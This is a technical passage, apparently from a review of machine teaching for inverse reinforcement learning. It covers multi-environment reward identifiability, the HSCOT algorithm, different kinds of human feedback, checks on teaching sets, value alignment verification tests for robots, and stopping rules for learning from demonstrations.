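where Φ(ξ) is the discounted total of each feature along ξ. The generalised class of a data set is the set of all weights that satisfy every constraint from it, whichever environment the constraint came from. If the data are optimal demonstrations that cover every state of one environment, this is the ordinary class.

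The definition covers four kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the teacher shows a trajectory that is at least as good as any alternative from the same starting state. In a pairwise comparison, she ranks any two trajectories. In a correction, she improves a trajectory the robot has just carried out, so both versions start in the same state. In an emergency stop, she halts the robot, which means standing still from then on is better than what the robot was about to do.

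### What one environment cannot reveal

Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Let V₁ be the span (all weighted sums) of the feature differences Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′) between trajectories possible in the first environment, and let V₂ be the same for the second. If V₂ contains a direction that is not in V₁, then some reward weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but conflict with feedback from the second.

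The proof uses a vector u that is perpendicular to everything in V₁ but not to everything in V₂. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights w* changes no comparison in the first environment. In the second environment, some difference has a non-zero dot product with u, so adding a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses the corresponding comparison.

For example, suppose the first environment is the six-cell grid and the second is a map that also has red cells. No trajectory in the six-cell grid enters a red cell, so u points along the red axis, and the learner can give red any weight.

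The proof requires unbounded weights. If the learner knows, for example, that no weight is larger than 10, the multiple of u needed to reverse a comparison may lie outside that range, and then the ambiguity does no harm in the second environment.

The theorem also doesn't explain the paper's pair of grids. The paper attributes the difference between the two classes to different spans, but the spans are the same. There are only two features, and trajectories in either grid differ both in length and in time spent on grey, so their differences span the whole plane. The same is true of the six-cell grid and the ring.

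These pairs are ambiguous because the teacher shows only optimal behaviour. Suppose instead that the teacher in the six-cell grid may compare any two trajectories from the top right, and compares one that ends after 20 cells with one that never ends. The endless trajectory has 1.216 more discounted time in total. If it spends d less discounted time on grey, and grey is r times as bad as white, it is better exactly when (r − 1)d is more than 1.216.

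The agent can step on and off the grey cell at any time, so the teacher can find trajectories with almost any small d. Her r is 3. She prefers the endless trajectory when d is 0.61 and the other one when d is 0.60, so the learner can infer that r is between 2.993 and 3.026. With finer choices of d, she can bring these limits as close to 3 as she wants. With unlimited comparisons in the six-cell grid, she can therefore teach a reward that also holds in the ring.

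If a feature is missing from an environment, the teacher can only teach its weight in another environment. If the feature is present but optimal behaviour doesn't show its exact weight, the teacher can change either the environment or the kind of feedback.

### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops

Larian and colleagues measured how much a few pieces of each kind of feedback narrow the class, using a single grid with two features. They drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of one kind and estimated the share of the unit disc of weights that remained, repeating this 100 times for each number of pieces. Demonstrations always left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge, because it gives several constraints for each state it visits, while a piece of any other kind gives one constraint in total.

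With unlimited feedback, the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and then stops. The paper states that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but in its measurements they had only come close by 15 to 20 queries.

These budgets count every query equally, regardless of the effort it takes. A person may find it easier to choose between two trajectories than to perform one, so a budget measured in minutes could produce a different ranking.

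Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons narrow the class strictly more than any other kind of feedback. Comparisons narrow it at least as much because the other three kinds are special cases of a comparison. To show that they narrow it strictly more, the proof in the appendix relies on the assumption that some comparison is not already implied by the other kind of feedback, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion.

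The assumption can fail. In the calculation for the six-cell grid, both trajectories start at the top right, so the teacher could give the same information through corrections. Unlimited corrections then determine the ratio as exactly as unlimited comparisons do.

The formulas for corrections and stops also need fixing. They require the corrected or halted trajectory to be better even when the teacher doesn't prefer it. Taken literally, the formula for stops would rule out the grid teacher's own weights, because standing still in the top right forever returns −10, while finishing the episode returns −4.0951. The proofs work if the formulas include only feedback that the teacher would give.

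A learner may also do better with several kinds of feedback at once. *Mavrl* (2026) gives each kind its own likelihood and treats it as separate evidence about one shared reward. On several benchmarks, the combined learner outperformed learners with a single kind of feedback, and its policies held up better when the environment changed.

### Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Larian and colleagues' algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), extends SCOT to a list of training environments. It is designed first to use few environments and second to use few pieces of feedback. The teacher knows the reward and all the training environments, and makes no errors.

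1. In each training environment, list the feedback the teacher could give, and work out the constraints that each piece carries.
2. Pool the constraints from all the environments and remove duplicates.
3. Add the environment that offers the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until the chosen environments offer the whole pool.
4. Within the chosen environments, add the piece of feedback that conveys the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until the feedback conveys the whole pool.

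SCOT removes every constraint that follows from the others, but HSCOT, as written in its pseudocode, removes only exact duplicates. The appendix discards implied constraints only to draw the regions for the 200 layouts.

The six-cell grid and the ring show what this costs. With the teacher's weights (−1, −3) and optimal demonstrations, the pool has seven constraints:

| Constraint | Six-cell grid | Ring |
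|---|---|---|
| w₀ ≤ 0 | yes | yes |
| w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ | yes | yes |
| w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | yes | yes |
| w₁ ≤ w₀ | yes | no |
| w₁ ≤ −0.9w₀ | no | yes |
| w₁ ≥ 3.786w₀ | no | yes |
| w₁ ≥ 9.1w₀ | no | yes |

HSCOT picks the ring first because it contains six of the seven constraints. It then adds the six-cell grid to cover the seventh, w₁ ≤ w₀, even though that constraint is redundant. It ends with one trajectory from the top right of each grid. Only two of the seven constraints are facets, the ones with 2.539 and 3.786, and the ring contains both. A teacher who first removed the implied constraints would also need two trajectories, but only one environment.

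With more features, the waste can be larger, as it was when Brown and Niekum ran SCOT with the implied constraints left in.

### Tests on held-out environments

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two domains, each with 50 environments that had the same reward weights but different layouts. One domain was a set of 6 × 6 grids, and the other was a navigation task with lava, where the reward had four features: the distance to the goal, standing on lava, standing next to lava, and a small cost per step. In each of 10 runs with different random seeds, they set aside 10 environments and taught in the other 40. The learner used the maximum-margin algorithm of Abbeel and Ng, and its regret was its average policy loss in the 10 environments set aside.

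The baseline, uniform teaching, used the same number of pieces of feedback but drew them at random from the training environments. The feedback was correct but chosen without regard to the constraints.

HSCOT had zero regret on the 6 × 6 grids with every kind of feedback and close to zero on the lava task. Uniform teaching left more regret in every case. HSCOT also covered the whole pool of constraints, as it must, because it doesn't stop until it has. Uniform teaching covered only a small fraction, but this is hard to interpret because the pool includes implied constraints, so a random set could convey every facet and still have low coverage.

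The next table gives the average number of environments in which the teacher gave feedback.

| Feedback | 6 × 6 grids, HSCOT | 6 × 6 grids, uniform | Lava, HSCOT | Lava, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The caption lists these numbers as out of 50 training environments, but only 40 remained after 10 were set aside. A teacher who picks one of 40 environments at random each time needs about 5.5 draws to reach 5.2 different ones, and about 7.7 draws to reach 7.1. HSCOT therefore probably used between five and eight demonstrations per run, with more than one in some environments. A small random set usually covers nearly as many environments as it has demonstrations, so using one or two fewer environments is weak evidence that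 HSCOT chooses them well.

The regret results are better evidence, since they show that a handful of well-chosen demonstrations can teach a reward that holds in layouts the teacher never used. They don't show how much of this comes from choosing environments, because the baselines included neither a teacher who stays in one environment nor ordinary SCOT with the pooled constraints. Larian and colleagues expect the reward to carry over because they draw the training and test environments from the same distribution, so the tests also don't show whether it would hold in a very different environment.

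Covering the pool isn't always enough when the feedback is emergency stops. In the appendix's maps of the 50 lava environments, average regret was zero with the other three kinds of feedback but 0.188 with stops, and stops left high regret in some training environments. The learner had received every constraint that stops can convey and still chose a harmful reward.

### Letting the learner choose the environments

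Environments can also be chosen without knowing the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why a reward stays uncertain. Representational uncertainty comes from changes to the reward that do not affect the optimal behaviour in any environment, such as rescaling it or adding the same amount to every state. Experimental uncertainty comes from the learner having seen too few environments, and Amin and Singh show how to remove it.

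Their result on adding a constant depends on their environments never ending. In the grid, where episodes can end, adding 1 to both of the teacher's weights gives (0, −2), under which the agent has no reason to finish the episode.

In their main result, the learner can choose any transitions between d states and sees the agent's complete optimal policy in each environment. It first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or move to its partner. The agent's choices reveal the better state in each pair, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The learner finds the worst state in the same way.

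Then the learner offers the agent a choice in every other state. The agent can stay there forever, or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent stays, the state is worth at least as much as the gamble. The learner adjusts α by binary search, separately for each state but in the same environments. On a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, it finds every reward to within ε after a number of environments that grows with log(d/ε). For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, 21 environments are enough.

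These are environments, each with a complete policy. Counted in state-action pairs, the total is about 2,100.

A teacher who knows the reward can teach it to any precision with four environments, regardless of the number of states. In the first environment, the agent can stay in its current state or move to the best one, and in the second, it can stay or move to the worst. The learner can tell from the agent's choices which states are best and worst. In the other two, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states. The teacher makes the gamble slightly better than staying in one environment and slightly worse in the other, so the agent's choices bracket each state's value. The learner only has to know beforehand that the reward isn't the same in every state.

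Experimenters usually can't set transitions at will. For them, Amin and Singh propose a greedy method that repeatedly picks the environment guaranteed to remove the largest volume of possible rewards, whichever of the remaining rewards is true. If the best strategy can guarantee to remove a certain volume with n environments, the greedy method comes within ε of that volume using at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the starting volume.

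They tested it on 10 × 10 mazes in which the learner could place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With the best single maze, the largest error in any cell was above 5. After 25 mazes, it was 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two random methods.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) adds a known task reward to the unknown one. For example, a driver's general preferences stay the same across tasks, while the reward for parking applies to only one. If the learner can choose the task rewards, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε), even if the transitions never change. Each demonstration again covers every state.

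The six-cell grid shows why known rewards are so useful. With a bonus of 0.99 on every white cell, the teacher still ends the episode, and with 1.01 she stays on white cells forever, so her white weight is between −1.01 and −0.99. A bonus on the grey cell gives the other weight in the same way. Because the bonuses have known units, the learner then knows the ratio of the weights and also their scale, which no change to the layout could have revealed.

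Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that can't choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task, and the human gives a demonstration only if that policy is worse than the optimal one by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that contains all the reward weights still possible, and acts on the weights at its centre. The demonstration after each mistake shows that the true weights lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around that half, whose volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times that of the old one, where d is the number of features.

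Weights within ε/2 of the true ones are never ruled out, so the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of features. With ε = 0.1, weights between −1 and 1, and normalised returns, that is about 48 mistakes for two features and 680 for eight. In the worst case, any learner makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. The upper limit holds for any sequence of tasks, but the learner may still not find the reward, because the tasks may stop revealing anything new.

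Amin and colleagues' result for a fixed environment complements Larian and colleagues' theorem. A learner that can choose the task rewards can find the weights to any precision if the feature counts of the available policies vary in every direction, but it never learns the weights along a direction with no variation. The precision gets worse as the smallest variation shrinks, so an environment where the feature counts vary in every direction can still be a poor place to learn.

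More recent methods let the learner choose which of its available environments the expert acts in. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the learner choose them one after another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds guarantees for an expert who is noisy in a known way. Its learner first goes through all the environments in turn, then asks for demonstrations in whichever one would add the most information about the still uncertain parts of the reward.

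After n rounds, the policy loss in the worst environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, but the length of the first phase required by the guarantee grows in proportion to that number. In the experiments, a much shorter first phase was enough, and the method needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as its baselines to learn an equally transferable reward.

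## Checking a finished set and using the minimum as a benchmark

Even a sound algorithm can select a set of demonstrations that fails to teach. The teacher may have left a state out of her calculation, or the learner may not reason as she assumed. She can find most of these faults with three checks, each needing more computation than the last.

### Checks for a teacher who knows the reward

The first check doesn't involve the learner. The teacher collects the vectors d₁, d₂, … of all the constraints that her demonstrations carry, then tests each facet w·n ≥ 0 of the behavioural equivalence class against them. The demonstrations convey the facet if n = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … for some non-negative coefficients, because any w that satisfies every demonstrated constraint then also satisfies w·n ≥ 0. A linear program searches for the coefficients. If none exist, a second program minimises w·n over the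 weights between −1 and 1 that satisfy the demonstrated constraints, and returns a reward that violates the facet but that the learner may still hold.

Suppose the grid teacher with weights (−1, −3) shows only "left, up" from the bottom middle. This trajectory gives the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Building the facet (2.539, −1) from them would take a negative coefficient, −1.539, on the first, so the check fails. The second program returns the weights (−1, −1), which make both colours equally bad and send a learner starting at the top right through the grey cell.

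If the class has an interior, this check agrees with SCOT's test, which looks for the facet itself among the demonstrated constraints. The two can differ when the teacher has a tie, because many lists of constraints then describe the same class. For the teacher with weights (−1, −2.539), demonstrations that give the tie and w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 also imply −w₀ ≥ 0, even if none of them gives that constraint directly.

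Rounding can also cause a false pass. Brown and colleagues' software merges constraints whose directions differ by less than about 0.8 degrees. In the grid, it would treat ratios of 2.6 and 2.539 as the same, so a teacher who needs exact behaviour should run the check on the unmerged constraints.

In the second check, the teacher runs the learner's actual algorithm on the demonstrations and computes the policy loss of the result in the real environment. This can expose wrong assumptions about the learner. For example, the learner with the wrong map of the terminal cell may lose 6.561 when it starts from the bottom right. The teacher should compute the loss from each starting state separately and count the wrong actions, since a small average loss can hide both wrong actions and a large loss from one state.

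A learner can succeed by luck in a single run even when the set lacks a facet. After the demonstration "left, up" from the bottom middle, the possible weights span 45 degrees, and the class takes up 21.5 of them. A learner that picks a direction at random within those 45 degrees therefore has a 48 per cent chance of behaving perfectly.

The third check is to draw many rewards that the learner still allows, plan with each, and find the worst loss. In this example, five draws would all miss the fault only 2.5 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of the remaining rewards are harmful, it takes 299 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

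The teacher should keep a drawn reward only if every demonstrated action is optimal under it, which means solving the MDP for each draw. Checking the draws against her own constraints instead would repeat any mistake in them. The single pair "down from the top right" passes the first check, and a maximum-likelihood learner given this pair also passes the second. But the pair fails the third check, because 86 per cent of the directions that a consistent learner keeps after seeing it reward white cells.

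Random draws almost never land on the edge of the class. The teacher can reach the edges by solving a linear program with random objectives, because its solutions lie at corners of the allowed region. For each corner, she should break ties in the way that is worst for her.

| Fault | Facet check | One run of the learner | Worst of many rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facet | caught | caught, unless the learner is lucky | caught with enough draws |
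| Learner doesn't know the teacher's later behaviour | missed | depends on the learner | caught if each draw is tested by planning |
| Tie on the edge of the class | missed | caught only if the learner picks an edge | caught if corners are included |
| Learner has a wrong map | missed | caught | caught only if planning uses the learner's map |

The checks cannot detect errors in the teacher's model of the environment. If that model omits the flood in the bottom-middle cell, none of the calculations will account for it.

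### Testing a learner with questions

A person may want to check a learner that someone else trained, without seeing the demonstrations it learned from. Brown and colleagues call this value alignment verification and compare it to a driving test. The tester writes one short list of questions that should work for any robot. Larian and colleagues call the problem the complement of machine teaching, because the tester asks the robot for answers instead of giving it examples with answers.

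If the robot acts optimally for some linear reward on the same features, a tester who knows her own weights can certify it exactly. She computes the differences in feature counts between her optimal and suboptimal actions, and the robot passes if its weights make all of them strictly positive. In the grid, this means w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀. She can obtain the robot's weights in several ways:

- She can ask for the weights directly, which takes one question.
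- She can ask for the rewards of at most k states, where k is the number of features. In the grid, one white cell and the grey cell are enough.
- She can ask for the robot's values and Q-values and work out the rewards from them. This takes at most k(d + 1) questions if an action can lead to at most d different states.

She can also check the robot without using the weights, by asking which of two trajectories it prefers. Two such questions are enough in the grid. The robot must prefer the detour to the short route when it starts from the top right, and it must prefer taking the detour at once to bumping into the wall first.

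The proof shows that every robot that passes is aligned, but an aligned robot can still fail. A tester with weights (−1, −2.539) is indifferent between the detour and the short route, so a robot with weights (−1, −4), which always takes the detour, behaves optimally by her weights. It fails because it would rather bump into the wall once and then take the detour than go through the grey cell, and she would not. The experiments on random grids could not reveal this problem because they measured accuracy only on misaligned robots.

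A tester who assumes nothing about a robot and can only watch its actions cannot certify it exactly. A robot that errs 1 per cent of the time in some state still has a 37 per cent chance of acting correctly there 100 times in a row. Brown and colleagues therefore propose three shorter tests, though these may pass a bad robot. The first checks the robot's action in every state where the best action is much better than the average one. The second checks only the states that produce the facets. The third checks the robot's action at each step of SCOT's trajectories.

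On random grids, the number of questions in the first test grew with grid size even when the number of features stayed the same. The facet test was short but passed more misaligned robots than the SCOT test, which was nearly perfect. The six-cell grid suggests why. Both facets can come from the top-right cell, so the facet test may cover only that cell, where a robot with weights (1, 0) may happen to answer "down". SCOT's trajectory also covers the bottom-left cell, where that robot never goes up.

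The tester may also be unable to write the reward down. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues asked a simulated human to compare pairs of trajectories, then removed the questions where the estimated difference in return was below ε and those whose answers followed from other questions. The best tests classified robots with 100 per cent accuracy, and one used only six of the original 100 questions. However, a robot counted as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on a much longer list of such questions, so the result doesn't directly measure driving. A pilot using the researchers' own preferences reached 72 per cent accuracy.

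### Certifying a robot for every environment

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build environments needs only two to certify a robot in all environments with the same states. These are the two gamble environments that a teacher uses to bracket the value of each state. The robot passes if it stays in every state when the gamble is slightly worse by the tester's reward, and gambles in every state when the gamble is slightly better.

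The tester can skip the two environments that show a learner which states are best and worst. A robot that passes must value the better gamble at least as highly as the worse one, so it can't prefer her worst state to her best. However, a robot that is indifferent between all states can still pass by luck.

The theorem is also supposed to cover environments with different discount factors, but the size of the gambles depends on the discount factor γ. If the test guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9, the same argument guarantees only a loss of at most 1.0 at γ = 0.99. A tester should therefore design the gambles for the highest discount factor she expects.

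### When the learner must judge for itself

A learner can't compute its policy loss, because it doesn't know the teacher's reward. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have it estimate the loss from its own beliefs. They divide the loss by the gap between the optimal policy and one that acts at random, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random. After each demonstration, the robot does the following:

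1. Sample rewards from its beliefs, and plan with the most probable reward.
2. Compute the normalised loss of this policy under each sampled reward.
3. Sort the losses and take the 95th percentile, moved up slightly to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, this is the 961st smallest loss.
4. Stop if this number is at most ε, and otherwise ask for another demonstration.

The percentile in step 3 is called the value-at-risk. Suppose a learner in the six-cell grid has seen "left, up" from the bottom middle, gives equal probability to every weight direction still possible, and may start in any of the five cells. If its policy goes through the grey cell from the top right, its value-at-risk is about 0.18, so it stops if ε is 0.2 but continues if ε is 0.1. Under the teacher's weights (−1, −3), its true normalised loss is only 0.016. The rule therefore suits a teacher who cares about policy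 loss, but the learner would stop too early for a teacher who wants identical behaviour.

Trinh and colleagues tested the rule on two discrete tasks, a grid and a driving task, and two continuous ones, a lunar lander and a robot that avoids lava. They compared it with two baselines. The first stopped when the policy had not changed for several demonstrations, and the second stopped when the policy predicted a set of held-back demonstrations. In the discrete tasks, the new rule needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than the second baseline and was almost always right about whether it had enough. The first baseline often used fewer demonstrations but stopped with a bad policy much more often, since a policy can stay the same just because the demonstrations repeat each other.

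Older guarantees bound the loss by estimating how often the expert visits each state. In the same kind of grid, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 1,624,056 demonstrations for a normalised loss of 0.1. The new rule needs far fewer because it makes assumptions about how the expert chooses actions, and its guarantee can fail if those assumptions are wrong. In one experiment, the rate of wrongly declaring success stayed below 5 per cent until about 20 per cent of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

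A good stopping rule doesn't make the demonstrations efficient. In the discrete simulations, where the demonstrated states were random, the original rule's variant, which measures improvement over a baseline policy, needed demonstrations in about 67 per cent of the states. The original rule needed a similar share. When 11 people chose the demonstrations, the original rule stopped after 22 per cent of the states in the grid and 25 per cent in the driving task. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose more informative states than random selection did. People rated the resulting policies slightly higher than those from the baselines, but the difference wasn't significant.

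### The minimum as a yardstick for active learners

A learner can also choose the states itself. When Trinh and colleagues let the robot ask about the state with the highest value-at-risk, it needed about 13 per cent fewer states than when they were chosen at random. That figure doesn't show how much better a perfect choice would have done. The smallest teaching set provides a benchmark, because a consistent learner that chooses its own questions can't be certain of the right behaviour with fewer answers than that set contains.

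Brown and Niekum used SCOT in this way to compare active learners on 100 random 10 × 10 grids with 10 features. Each query named a state, and the answer was an optimal trajectory of 20 steps from there. After each answer, the learner found the most probable reward by Bayesian IRL and planned with it. The comparison included random queries and three strategies from earlier work:

- Maximum entropy asks about the state where the learner is least sure which action the teacher would take.
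- Maximum information gain asks for the trajectory expected to change the learner's beliefs the most.
- Maximum value-at-risk asks about the state where the 95th percentile of the learner's policy loss is highest.

The three strategies did about equally well at first. Later, information gain and value-at-risk did better, and value-at-risk came close to SCOT, while entropy ended no better than random queries. One likely reason is that entropy doesn't account for how much reward a wrong action would lose. If two actions are equally good under every reward the learner still considers, the learner stays unsure which one the teacher will take, however often it asks. The value-at-risk in that state is zero because neither action loses any reward, so a learner using value-at-risk queries other states.

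SCOT's line on such a graph is only an approximate lower bound because the greedy method can use more demonstrations than necessary, so a clever learner could match or beat it. With four actions, a 20-step trajectory can convey up to 60 facets, and the worst-case guarantee then allows a greedy set 4.7 times the minimum size. A benchmark should therefore also report the lower bound from the linear relaxation of the cover problem.

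The policy loss curve has another weakness, because SCOT doesn't necessarily begin with the demonstrations that reduce loss the most. An active learner could therefore have a lower loss than SCOT's learner after the same number of demonstrations. Even a minimum set cover would not fix this, because its size bounds how soon the learner can be certain, not its loss before then.

Later papers use SCOT more as a competing teacher than as a bound. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) compares it with teachers that adapt to a maximum-entropy IRL learner, including one that knows the learner's current weights and steers them towards the target. SCOT computes its whole set before training. Once the learner has seen that set, the teacher continues with random demonstrations, so the rest of the SCOT curve mostly measures random teaching.

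*Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) criticizes SCOT and the volume method for ignoring the learner's algorithm and not specifying an order for the demonstrations. These omissions matter when the learner can't process the whole set at once. The minimum for a consistent learner isn't a lower bound for such a learner, which may reach the right behaviour before it has seen every facet. The learner may also need more demonstrations than the minimum, because it may have to see the same one several times.
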